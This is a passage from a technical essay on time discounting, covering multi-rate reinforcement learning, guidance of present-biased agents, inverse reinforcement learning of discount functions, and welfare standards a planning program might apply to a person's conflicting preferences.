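An uncertain hazard can therefore explain a hyperbolic pattern in answers given on one day. It doesn't explain why people in Amsterdam planned to eat fruit but took chocolate a week later, because both snacks were equally certain to be available.

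### Learning values at many exponential rates

Programs often have to learn values from experience. In reinforcement learning, an agent does this by trying actions, observing the rewards and gradually improving its policy. Many reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of the previous state's value towards the reward it received plus δ times its estimate for the next state. This update doesn't work directly with hyperbolic discounting.

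Fedus and colleagues get around the problem by learning many exponential values at once. When k = 1,

∫₀¹ δ^t dδ = 1/(1 + t),

so the hyperbolic weight at any delay is the average of the exponential weights over all values of δ from 0 to 1. For other values of k, the average gives a weight of (1/k)·δ^(1/k − 1) to each δ. If the policy is held fixed, its hyperbolic value is the same weighted average of its exponential values. The agent can learn the value for each of a limited number of δs with ordinary methods and add them up to approximate the hyperbolic value.

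Combining the values computed for different δ evaluates a policy but doesn't settle how the agent treats its later choices. If all the values describe the policy the agent will follow, choosing the action with the highest combined value at every step is sophisticated planning. If each value instead describes the best policy for its own δ, the total combines several incompatible plans and may be higher than any single plan could achieve.

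The researchers first tested the method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. The path with a reward of i is i² steps long. In each test, the agent may die before it reaches the reward, at an unknown hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 should therefore give the correct values. The mean squared error of the learned values was 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for the exponential functions the researchers tried.

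Exponential discounting with δ = 0.975 still picked the best path, but it undervalued long ones. It valued a reward of 10 after 100 steps at 0.8 instead of the correct 1.67. The hyperbolic method's advantage shrank when its assumptions were wrong. With twice the correct k, its error was 0.493, and when the hazard came from a uniform distribution, its error was 0.235, against 0.266 for the best exponential. Pathworld involves only one decision, so the agent never has a chance to change its plan. In a longer problem, an agent that restarted with the same k at every step would ignore the evidence its survival gives about the hazard.

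Fedus and colleagues tested a hyperbolic agent on 19 Atari video games, and it beat Rainbow, a strong exponential agent, on 14 of them. But a third agent, which learned values at many discount rates and chose its actions with a single exponential, did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning about several time horizons, which may help the agent represent the game better, rather than from choosing actions hyperbolically.

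More recently, *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) combines the rates flexibly by training a small network to set the weight of each exponential value in each state. The paper tests this on three grid-world tasks in succession, whose best discount factors differed. One task rewarded a horizon of about 16 to 32 steps, while another needed about 128. Across ten runs, the agent's total reward stayed between 36 and 40 out of 40. In the third task, however, the network favoured poorly performing discount factors in about half the runs, so its weights are not a reliable guide to the best horizon.

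The goal in that study was to collect as much undiscounted reward as possible, and the discount factors served only to help learning. A program that plans for a person needs to keep this use of discounting separate from her time preferences. If it chose whichever δ made its training most stable, it could make her plans far more or less patient than she is.

Learning a sophisticated policy is even harder, because each self's best action depends on the policy of later selves, which changes as the agent learns. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on this problem in continuous time as very limited.

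### Plans that the person carries out

Sometimes a program can only lay out the steps, and the person decides at each one whether to continue. In 2014 Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren proposed a model of such plans. It represents a project as a graph, with a starting point, a goal, and arrows for the tasks that lead from one stage to the next. Each task has a cost, and reaching the goal brings a reward R. At each stage the person considers every remaining route and calculates

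perceived cost = cost of the next task + β × (cost of all later tasks).

She abandons the project if the route with the lowest perceived cost exceeds βR. Otherwise she does the first task on that route and then reconsiders, so she is a naive planner with δ = 1.

A quasi-hyperbolic discounter may start a project that she won't finish. Suppose she multiplies future effort and rewards by β = 0.5, and a project has two tasks that take 2 and 10 units of effort and a final reward worth 18 units. At the start, she perceives the effort as 2 + 5 = 7 and the reward as 9, so she begins. After the first task, she faces an effort of 10 for a reward she still perceives as 9, so she gives up, although finishing would have been worthwhile. If the program can divide the second task into two parts that take 5 units each and fall on different days, she perceives the remaining effort as 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 and continues.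 She then faces an effort of 5 and finishes.

*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) considers how someone can steer a present-biased person through particular steps by adding or removing tasks. In its example, Bob, an engineer, has to build a document-analysis system, and his team lead, Alice, wants him to carry out a full evaluation. Bob's β is 0.5, so he perceives his reward of 36 as 18.

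| Bob's route | Costs of the tasks | Perceived cost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut with minimal checks | 10, 2, 10 | 16 |
| Simplified version | 10, 8, 8 | 18 |
| Full evaluation | 10, 10, 10 | 20 |

Bob takes the shortcut. If Alice removes it, he chooses the simplified version, because he would rather give up than start the full evaluation. Alice therefore also adds a link, with a cost of 1, from the simplified route to the full evaluation. Bob still starts the simplified route. After the first task, he sees a cost of 8 + 4 = 12 if he continues and 1 + 0.5 × (10 + 10) = 11 if he takes the link, so he takes the link and completes the full evaluation.

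Alice succeeds by exploiting Bob's present bias. His tasks cost 31 units in total, compared with 22 for the shortcut. He would have refused this route at the start because its perceived cost was 20.5.

Finding the smallest set of changes that works is computationally hard in general. Belova and colleagues prove that it is hard even for graphs that are almost as simple as a tree. Having few stages doesn't necessarily help, because many alternative tasks can connect the same two stages. They also give an algorithm that is efficient when the graph is close to a tree and the routes to the goal have few distinct total costs. A program may not need this algorithm for one person's project. With 20 possible changes, there are about a million combinations, and a computer can simulate the person's choices under each one.

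Uncertainty about β is probably the greater obstacle. Alice's changes work only if Bob's β is at least 0.5 and below about 0.58. If it is 0.45, he abandons the project at the start because he perceives a cost of 17.2 and a reward of 16.2. If it is 0.6, he stays on the simplified route and skips the evaluation, because that route then seems to cost 12.8 and the link 13. Few measurements of one person's β are that precise, so before relying on a plan, a program should simulate it over the whole range of plausible values.

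## Inferring a person's discounting from observed behaviour

A program often has records of its user's behaviour, such as her card payments, her gym visits or the dates on which she finished her work, but no answers to questions about her time preferences. Collecting these records takes none of her time, and every choice in them had real consequences, but they are harder to interpret than answers to a questionnaire. A question offering $50 today or $80 in 30 days specifies both sums and both dates. If she skips the gym, the program has to estimate from that one action how unpleasant she finds exercise, how much she values the later benefit and how she discounts it.

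Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a person's actions and looks for rewards and discounting that would make them likely, whereas a planner starts with rewards and a discount function and works out what to do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, though economists had studied a version of it, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Engineers who only want a machine to imitate an expert can use any rewards that reproduce the expert's behaviour, but a program that acts for someone needs the rewards she actually cares about.

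### The likelihood of an action

*Dynamic discrete choice* and inverse reinforcement learning share a standard model of behaviour, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets out. Let Q(s, a) be the value to the person of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows, after discounting. The probability that she takes it is

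P(a | s) = exp[θQ(s, a)] / Σ_b exp[θQ(s, b)],

where the sum covers every action b open to her. With two options, this is the logistic rule from the section on adaptive questions, and θ again measures how consistently she chooses. The likelihood of a whole record is the product of these probabilities. The program looks for the rewards, discount function and θ that make the product large.

Several combinations can do equally well. Suppose that each month a man either spends $100 on a night out, worth 9 units of utility to him at once, or buys a travel voucher that he can use in a year. If the trip is worth 16 units and he gives a one-year delay a weight of 0.45, the voucher is worth 7.2 units to him now. If the trip is worth only 8 units and the weight is 0.9, the voucher is again worth 7.2. With θ = 0.5, he goes out with a probability of

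1/(1 + exp[−0.5 × (9 − 7.2)]) ≈ 71 percent

in both cases. Ten years of monthly purchases wouldn't help the program choose between them, because the likelihood depends only on the weight multiplied by the reward. But a planner that gave both dates equal weight would buy the voucher for a man who gets 16 units from the trip and pay for the night out if he gets 8.

### Separating β from δ in purchase records

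Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a general version of this result for sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounters. For any values of β and δ, some set of utilities reproduces the observed choices exactly. To rule out some values, an analyst needs pairs of situations in which an action has the same immediate utility but different future consequences. If the person acts differently in the two situations, the reason must be how much she cares about the future.

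Their application uses household purchases of margarine. The price of a rival brand doesn't affect how much a shopper enjoys the brand she buys today. But if buying a brand makes her loyal to it, a shopper who looks ahead should consider what she might later pay for the alternatives. An earlier analysis of the same data assumed that β = 1 and estimated a weekly δ of 0.41. With that δ, a benefit four weeks away has a weight of only 0.03, so these shoppers hardly looked ahead.

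Two suitable pairs of situations usually leave only a finite number of possible combinations of β and δ. The data must also cover at least three periods, because a choice that affects only the next period depends on the product βδ. Even then, Abbring and colleagues find that analysts can estimate the product precisely but get poor estimates of β and δ separately.

Suppose one person has β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, and another has β = 0.75 and δ = 0.887. Both give the next period a weight of 0.665, but they give the period after it weights of 0.63 and 0.59 respectively. If each chooses repeatedly between 6 units now and 10 units two periods away, with θ = 1, the first waits 58 percent of the time and the second 47 percent. Even an observer who knew the rewards exactly would need about 90 such choices for this gap to be twice the sampling error.

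Economists have fitted similar models to decisions about mammograms, welfare benefits and insecticide-treated mosquito nets. The mammogram study's main proof was meant to show that such data could identify present bias, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that the proof was incorrect. The margarine paper dates from 2020, and the version released in 2025 omits its estimates of present bias because the surviving authors could not access the data. This version therefore supports the method's logic but adds no field estimate of β.

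### The Donut Store and the Vegetarian Cafe

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers a person's preferences and biases together. It is meant for cases such as a man who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. A model that treats his lapses as random errors may predict his behaviour well and still infer that he values smoking more than his health.

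Their main example is set on a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, and D2 is beside the shortest route to the cafe. Alice sets off along that route but stops at D2 and eats a donut. Beth takes a longer route that avoids D2 and reaches the cafe.

Evans and colleagues give each place one utility on arrival and another a step later, so that a donut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. Their agents discount hyperbolically. The value of an action at delay d is

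EU(a, d) = U(a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of the next action at delay d + 1.

To predict that next action, a naive agent keeps counting the delay from today, while a sophisticated one counts it from zero again.

To see how this produces the two paths, suppose k = 1 and a donut gives 10 units on arrival and takes away 10 a step later. The cafe gives 3 units at each of those times. D1 is 3 steps from the start, D2 is 4, and the cafe is 6 by the direct route or 8 by the detour.

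| Position | Value of the nearest donut | Value of the cafe by the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50 | 3/7 + 3/8 = 0.80 |
| One step from D2 | 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 | 3/4 + 3/5 = 1.35 |

Alice is naive, so she heads for the cafe and changes her mind beside D2. Beth foresees that she would do the same. She values reaching the cafe by the detour at 3/9 + 3/10 = 0.63, more than she values going straight to D1, so she takes the longer walk.

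The program has to work backwards from Alice's path to her preferences. If everything except the cafe's utility were known, her path would imply that the cafe gives between 1.9 and 3.7 units at each point. With less, she would have gone straight to D1, and with more, she would have walked past D2. The other quantities are also unknown, so Evans and colleagues' program starts with uniform priors over the utilities, k, the noise, Alice's beliefs about which places are open, and whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated. It then updates all of them together. When it assumes that Alice knows which places are open, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive, and that if she is naive, she values the cafe somewhat more than the donut.

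A model without time inconsistency cannot explain the same path well. If Alice preferred donuts, she should have gone to D1, and if she preferred the cafe, she should have kept walking. The model must treat one of her moves as a mistake, unless it also allows for false beliefs or a preference for D2's donuts.

Evans and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on three outings, in which one person ate at the Donut Store twice and took Beth's detour to the cafe once. Their program gave a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the cafe. Using the model without time inconsistency, they inferred that the person preferred donuts and that the detour was noise. That model's predictions about later choices were also much vaguer.

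### Comparison with human judgements

Alice is fictional, so the researchers tested the program against other people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two outings that suggested a preference for the cafe, then one of the two paths. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it.

In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing earlier outings. The three most likely types of explanation for each path were the same for the participants and the program. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. In a false-belief explanation, for example, Alice might not have known that D1 was open. Temptation explains her path only if the cafe's utility falls within a narrow range, so a single path gives it limited support.

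Fifty people in the third experiment judged the three outings, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe. This is close to the program's 59 percent, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the group may not have favoured either answer. Agreement with observers is also a weak test, because if people tend to see temptation where there is none, a program that matches them will make the same error. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

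### Ambiguity that remains with unlimited data

More observations would reduce the program's uncertainty about Alice, but Skalse and Abate prove that some ambiguity would remain no matter how long it observed her. They build three models of noisy behaviour by applying the softmax rule to the values of a resolute, a naive and a sophisticated agent. They then assume that the observer knows the right model, the discount function, the noise and the exact probability of every action in every state.

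The softmax rule depends only on differences in value between actions available in the same state. If changing the rewards shifts the value of all those actions by the same amount, the person's behaviour stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that for naive and sophisticated agents, the reward functions that fit the data are exactly those related in this way. They don't have an exact result for resolute agents, whose actions can depend on the time as well as the state.

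The gym example from the opening section shows how different the remaining explanations can be. Suppose the program has the correct information that a woman is naive and that her discount function is 1/(1 + t).

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 1 |
| Value of buying, at the start | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | 1, with no plan to exercise |
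| Value of exercising, once a member | −16 + 15 = −1 | −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 |

If going home is worth 0 and θ = 1, both explanations predict that she buys the membership 73 percent of the time and, once she has it, goes home 73 percent of the time. In the first, she wants to get fit but fails to follow through. In the second, she likes being a member but benefits little from exercise. A planner using δ = 0.95 would send her to the gym under the first explanation and let her go home under the second.

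Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises in almost any environment where a person's actions affect what happens next. In such an environment, whatever her true rewards are, other rewards fit her behaviour equally well but have different best plans under an exponential function. The only exception is an exponential whose weight on the next period equals hers. If she discounts by 1/(1 + t), that exponential has a δ of 0.5, and even it can fail in some environments with longer horizons.

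The ambiguity matters little if the program only predicts what she will do at the same gym. It becomes serious if the program infers her rewards with one discount function and plans with another, as it would to correct for her present bias.

Still, these theorems show that misleading rewards exist, and other evidence can give a program reason to reject them. For instance, medical evidence makes it unlikely that exercise has almost no later benefit. But the program can't just pick the simplest explanation. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that one set of behaviour and a preference for simplicity aren't enough to recover both a person's rewards and her way of choosing.

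### Inferring rewards with the wrong discount function

So far the program has known the discount function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what happens when it uses a slightly wrong one. They measure the distance between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. For exponential discounting, they prove that any error in δ, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two sets of rewards are almost unrelated.

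The reason is that large rewards can cancel under one value of δ but not under another. Suppose the program uses a δ of 0.96 and infers a reward of −960 for enrolling on a course and 1,000 in the next period. These cancel, since 0.96 × 1,000 = 960, so the woman's behaviour can't provide evidence against them. If her δ is really 0.95, together they are worth −10 to her. When her true rewards are only a few units each, a difference of 10 is enough to reverse the program's advice about the course.

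By contrast, Skalse and Abate had shown earlier that a wrong value of θ does no such harm, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A designer should therefore worry much more about the discount function than about the exact amount of noise. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and ruling out implausibly large rewards might avoid it. The 2024 paper does not settle whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic agents.

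Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured average errors in simulations and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They created 20 random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness and a form of hyperbolic discounting. When the program wrongly assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random noise, its inferences could be worse than its prior, so ignoring the behaviour would have been better. Compared with assuming noisy rationality, it often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, and it also did better when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another.

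These results are consistent with the theorem. Each of Chan and colleagues' reward functions had three unknown numbers with four possible values, which left little room for huge rewards that cancel out. A program that learns rewards for thousands of situations has far more room for them, so it should restrict rewards to plausible sizes and check whether its advice changes with the discount function.

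### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the program models the bias correctly. With enough data, this was true of seven of the eight biases at one or more strengths.

A rational person may act the same way under many different rewards. In a driving simulation, a driver that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four reward functions tested, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one it had. A driver that planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake when its reward function gave enough weight to speed, and merged normally otherwise. This difference supplied about half the information needed to identify the reward function.

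Alice's walk is informative for the same reason. If she didn't discount and went straight to the cafe, the program could infer only that the cafe is better than a donut. Her change of mind beside D2 also puts an upper limit on how much better the cafe is.

This advantage depends on knowing the bias in detail, and the simulations provide only indirect evidence about ordinary hyperbolic discounting. In Chan and colleagues' version, a single reward R after a delay t is worth R/(1 + kRt), so larger rewards lose value faster. People usually discount larger rewards less steeply, a pattern called the magnitude effect.

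### Data that narrow the ambiguity

Choices made in advance can distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary behaviour equally well. Suppose the gym member can book a class six periods ahead. Under the first explanation, the class is worth −16/7 + 30/8 = 1.46 to her, and with θ = 1 she books it 81 percent of the time. Under the second, it is worth −1.5/7 + 1/8 = −0.09, and she books it 48 percent of the time. If she often books classes and then skips them, the first explanation becomes much more likely.

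Varying the delay helps distinguish the two explanations for the man's choices between nights out and travel vouchers. If he discounts exponentially and the voucher becomes usable after six months, it is worth 10.7 units to him under the first explanation and 7.6 under the second. He would then go out 30 percent of the time under the first explanation and 67 percent under the second. Fewer than ten such purchases could give a reasonable indication of which explanation is right. Purchases with a one-year delay would not help, however many were observed.

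More generally, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences across several environments, the inferred rewards will carry over to new environments, even if some ambiguity remains.

Abbring and colleagues think a person's willingness to restrict her later choices may be better evidence than ordinary purchases. A gym member who agrees to pay a fine for each missed class, with nothing in return, probably wants to exercise more than her attendance suggests. Neither refusing nor accepting such a contract is conclusive, though, since a naive person sees no need for the fine and some gym members signed contracts to exercise less.

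With even a few direct questions, a program can estimate the discount function separately and use the behaviour to find the rewards. If the man's answers show that his weight for a one-year delay is between 0.85 and 0.95, the trip must be worth between 7.6 and 8.5 units to him. The night out, at 9 units, is better across that whole range, so the program doesn't need a more precise answer.

None of these methods works well if the person changes during the observation period. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human error assume a fixed policy. But a new gym member who stops going after a month, for example, may have discovered that she dislikes it.

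Her discounting may vary too. In a model of credit, *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that random changes in discounting from one date to the next can produce the same reversals as a quasi-hyperbolic function. A program therefore can't tell from a single cancelled booking whether she has a stable present bias or was unusually impatient that day. Repeated bookings for the same class would help, because random changes should sometimes lead her to attend classes she had decided in advance to skip, while a stable bias should not.

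## Which valuation a system should act on

An estimate of how a woman discounts lets a program predict what she will choose, but doesn't determine what it should choose for her. Suppose she can have 100 units of enjoyment now or 130 in a year, and discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 a year. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 130, or about 86.5 units, to her today, so she will take the 100. With β set to 1, waiting is worth 0.95 × 130 = 123.5 units, which favors waiting.

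A program can use both figures in one plan. Suppose it prepares for this choice a year ahead, forecasting her behavior with β = 0.7 and judging the result with β = 1. It forecasts that she will take the 100 if she decides on the day, so leaving the decision open is worth 100 units at that date. Making sure she waits is worth 123.5, which would justify an arrangement costing her up to 23.5 units. If the program also forecast with β = 1, it would predict that she would wait anyway and would arrange nothing.

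Economists have proposed several standards for judging the result, but the program can't check any of them against what she does, the way it can check its forecast.

### The moment of choice and the long run

One standard is her preference at the moment of choice, which favours the 100. A program that follows it doesn't override her current judgment. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes the argument that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and intellectualise it too much from a distance. But a year earlier she would have preferred the 130, which was then worth 0.7 × 0.95² × 130 = 82.1 units to her, while the 100 was worth 66.5. A program that always followed her current preference would help her plan to take the 130 and then, a year later, help her take the 100 instead.

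O'Donoghue and Rabin judge welfare by a person's long-run preferences, which means setting β to 1. By that standard, the program should wait. She prefers the 130 on every date before the offer and the 100 only on the day itself. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that counting dates is enough to decide which preference to follow. Counting how often people face each kind of choice might instead favour the short-run view. A person may also judge best in an unusual situation.

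The long-run standard also corrects present bias by setting β to 1, but it accepts whatever δ the program measured. For distant outcomes such as retirement, δ can matter far more. Suppose she can have 100 units now or 400 in 30 years, and her measured δ is 0.95 per year. The later reward is worth 60 units to her with β = 0.7 and 86 with β = 1, so she should take the 100 either way. With δ = 0.98 and β = 1, the later reward would be worth 218, and she should wait.

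### Improvements for every successive self

Some economists count a change as an improvement only if it makes at least one of a person's successive selves better off and none worse off. This criterion avoids favoring one self over another, but it cannot rank the two options here. Today's self prefers the 100, while next year's self prefers the 130 because she gets nothing if the 100 is chosen.

The standard is more useful when choices repeat. Suppose the same offer comes again next year. To today's self, taking the 100 both times is worth 100 + 66.5 = 166.5 units, and waiting both times is worth 0.7 × (123.5 + 117.3) = 168.6. Next year's self also gains from waiting both times, because she gets 130 units at once and another 130 a year later, instead of 100. The self after that gets 130 instead of nothing. The program can therefore recommend waiting both times without favouring one self over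 another.

It still can't choose between waiting both times and the plan she likes best today, which is to take the 100 now and wait next year. She values that plan at 182.1 today.

Bernheim and Rangel also object that a plan saving all consumption for the final period always passes the test. Economists usually assume that each self cares only about the present and future, so the last self loses from any plan that gives her less. The plan passes even for someone with β = 1, who might find it absurd.

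### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel propose to follow a person's choices where they agree and accept that there is no answer where they conflict. They call one option unambiguously better than another if she never chooses the other when both are available, regardless of when she chooses, whether she decides all at once or in stages, or any other feature of the setting. They prove that these comparisons are never circular and that, among standards that never overrule a choice, none settles more cases than theirs.

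For a quasi-hyperbolic discounter who foresees her later choices, they reduce the rule to a calculation. Plan A is unambiguously better than plan B if

u(a₀) + βδ·u(a₁) + (βδ)²·u(a₂) + … > u(b₀) + βδ·u(b₁) + βδ²·u(b₂) + …

Plan B gets her ordinary weights. Plan A gets harsher ones, because she might decide in stages and apply β again at each stage.

The result depends on how far back the program counts choices. If it counts only choices from today onwards, the 100 is unambiguously better, since 100 is more than 86.5. If it also counts a choice made a year earlier, neither option is unambiguously better. Valued from that earlier date, the 100 is worth 66.5 under both the harsher and the ordinary weights, while the 130 is worth 57.5 under the harsher weights and 82.1 under the ordinary ones. Neither option's value under the harsher weights exceeds the other's value under the ordinary weights.

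When periods are short, the rule can leave almost every choice undecided. Suppose β is 0.95, the periods are days, and there is no steady discounting. If asked directly, the woman would give up 100 units today for anything above about 105 in 30 days. But the rule counts waiting as unambiguously better only if the later reward exceeds about 466 units, because a series of daily decisions could lead her to accept 5 percent less each day. For a reward a year away, the threshold is more than 10 billion. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that in such cases their rule may help with brief procrastination but not with retirement.

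They suggest that an analyst could narrow the range of choices that count by excluding those in which the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know where the traffic comes from and don't want to be hit, so an analyst shouldn't treat the step as evidence of what they want.

Another possibility is to consider only decisions that settle the whole plan at once rather than in stages. For ordinary savings problems, the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the first date. If the first period is short, this is close to the long-run standard, because β affects all the later periods equally. But someone still has to choose the first date. A program that began its plan a year before the offer would wait, while one that began today would take the 100.

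### When resisting temptation is a cost

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different account in 2001. In their model, the person has one consistent set of preferences, but a tempting option can make her worse off even if she resists it. Suppose that u measures how good an option is for her and v how tempting it is. A set of options A is then worth

max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

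If she gives in to the most tempting option, the two v terms cancel and she gets that option's ordinary value. If she resists, she gets the ordinary value of the option she chooses, minus the difference in temptation between the most tempting option and that one.

Suppose u is 100 for the early reward and 123.5 for the later one, and resisting the early reward reduces her utility by 30. Waiting is then worth 93.5, so she takes the early reward. If the program removes the early option before it tempts her, she gets 123.5. But if it blocks the option at the last minute and she still craves it, she may end up with 93.5, which is less than the 100 she would have gotten from the early reward. The long-run standard leaves out this loss because it includes only the two rewards.

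The burden of resisting is hard to measure. Cohen and colleagues note that models of temptation and models of successive selves make similar and sometimes identical predictions about behaviour. If the temptation model is right, her taking the 100 shows only that the burden of resisting would exceed 23.5 units. The program could ask what she would give up to avoid seeing the offer, but people's demand for commitment is an unreliable guide to whether they need it.

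### The person's considered instruction

The program could also ask her in advance which of her preferences it should follow. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants from longer commitments, which include preferences about which motives should govern a person's actions. If she has thought about it and says, "When this offer comes, make me wait," following her instruction respects her judgement about her own life. She might instead say that she likes being spontaneous and wants the program not to interfere with such offers.

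Bernheim and Rangel object that this instruction is another choice made at a distance, so it can't provide a neutral way to decide between her distant preference for the 130 and her immediate preference for the 100. Asking her which instruction should prevail only adds a further choice, and her answers may not agree. Their objection shows that choices alone can't prove that a considered instruction should win, but a program can still give it more weight for other reasons, such as the time and information she had when she made it.

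Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences, because people often construct an answer from the wording and the alternatives in front of them. For example, "Should I protect your savings?" and "Should I stop you from using your own money?" could describe the same arrangement but get different answers. A program should describe the arrangement both ways, show its consequences in numbers, and ask again on another day before relying on the answer.

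The table shows how large the later reward must be for each standard to favour waiting over the 100 units now.

| Standard | Later reward needed to favour waiting | Result with 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference at the moment of choice | More than 150.4 | Take the 100 |
| Long-run preference | More than 105.3 | Wait |
| Improvement for every self | More than 150.4; never favours taking the 100 | No answer |
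| Unambiguous choice, from today | More than 150.4 | Take the 100 |
| Unambiguous choice, from a year earlier | More than 150.4; favours the 100 below 105.3 | No answer |
| Costly temptation, if resisting costs 30 | More than 136.8, or 105.3 if the program removes the temptation | Remove the early option, or let her take it |
| Considered instruction | Whatever she has specified | Follow the instruction |

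Above 150.4 units, waiting is better by every standard based on her discounting, so the program needs a theory of welfare only for offers below that. To avoid the dispute, the program could try to measure which option makes her happier, but Bernheim argues that attempts to measure well-being directly also run into serious conceptual difficulties.

### Whether discounting one's own future is irrational

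Under the long-run standard, her preference for the 100 is a lapse. Many philosophers have gone further and called any discounting of one's own future irrational. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that the date of a benefit alone gives a person no reason to care about it more or less. On his view, she may discount for the chance that she will die first, but if she is certain to enjoy the later reward, she should count it as 130 units.

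In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is the psychological connections between her earlier and later selves, such as memories, intentions and character traits. These connections weaken over time, so she may reasonably care less about a distant self with whom she has little in common. Parfit didn't think this excused great imprudence, which he suggested might be morally wrong, much as harming another person is.

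His argument justifies δ much better than β. The woman gives next year about a third less weight than today, but gives the year after only 5 percent less than next year. For fading connections to justify both figures, she would have to lose about a third of her connection to her present self in the coming year and almost none in the following one. The same would have to be true again when next year arrived. A slow decline over decades is more plausible, and it would support some steady discounting but little present bias.

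The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that the usual version of this defence supports only a kind of discounting that others could exploit. Suppose the woman holds a claim to the 100 units. She would pay a small fee a year ahead to exchange it for the 130, then another fee on the day to exchange it back. She would end up with her original claim, minus two fees, unless she foresaw the second exchange and refused the first.

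Brian Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* (2015) offers a reply to this kind of criticism. Hedden holds that rationality is about how a person's attitudes fit together at one time, with no separate requirement that they agree across time. On this view, each exchange could be reasonable when she makes it, even though the two together leave her poorer.

A program can help a person without first settling whether their preference is irrational. David Hume denied that reason can condemn a preference for a lesser good. Yet in a passage that Cohen and colleagues quote, he calls the pull of nearby pleasures a "natural infirmity" and says he would gladly accept some way of restraining himself. A person can therefore want help with a preference that isn't irrational. Even if the preference is irrational, that alone doesn't give anyone else the right to overrule it.

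### Error, risk and taste

She could value the later reward at 86.5 units for several reasons, and these call for different responses. The standards so far rely on β = 0.7 describing what she values.

She may have misjudged the comparison, as people did when they valued shrinking payments that involved no delay. In a model that Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, describe, a person's average answer is

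λa\* + (1 − λ)d,

where a\* is the answer she would give without error, d is a default that she falls back on, and λ measures how much she relies on a\*. Suppose that a reward in a year is really worth 95 percent of its size to her, but she gives equal weight to this figure and to a default of 38 percent. Her average answer is then 66.5 percent, exactly what β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 imply. The program should help her make the comparison and let her answer again. It shouldn't just replace her answer with its own correction, because many combinations of λ, d and a\* would produce the same 66.5 percent. If she still prefers the 100 after a clear explanation, error becomes a less likely cause.

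She may instead doubt that the later reward will come. If she discounts it by 5 percent a year and gives it a 70 percent chance of arriving, she again values it at 86.5 units. Setting β to 1 would be a serious mistake here, because it would treat a risky promise as certain. The program should estimate the risk separately. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of the reward arriving is above 100/123.5, or about 81 percent. If the program has good evidence that the chance is 98 percent, it can show her the evidence and recommend waiting. If the chance really is 70 percent, she is right to take the 100. Uncertainty about the size of the risk can make discounting look hyperbolic, and the program should revise its estimate as evidence about the particular promise comes in.

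Finally, she may understand the figures, trust the promise and care that much less about next year. Suppose she discounts exponentially with δ = 0.665. She takes the 100 today and would have made the same choice a year ago, when the two rewards were worth 66.5 and 57.5 units to her. She has no present bias to correct, and every standard based on her choices before or at the offer favours the 100. A program that made her wait would be acting on someone else's time preference instead of hers.

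These causes can also combine. If the chance of receiving the 130 is 90 percent and the rest of the gap comes from error, waiting is worth about 111 units and she should wait. To separate the causes, the program needs to ask how likely she thinks the reward is, how sure she is of her answer, and what she would choose if both rewards were further away. It also needs to ask what she wants it to do if her choice reverses, because even someone who doesn't doubt the reward and makes no errors may be present-biased.

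### Ranking payments by market rates

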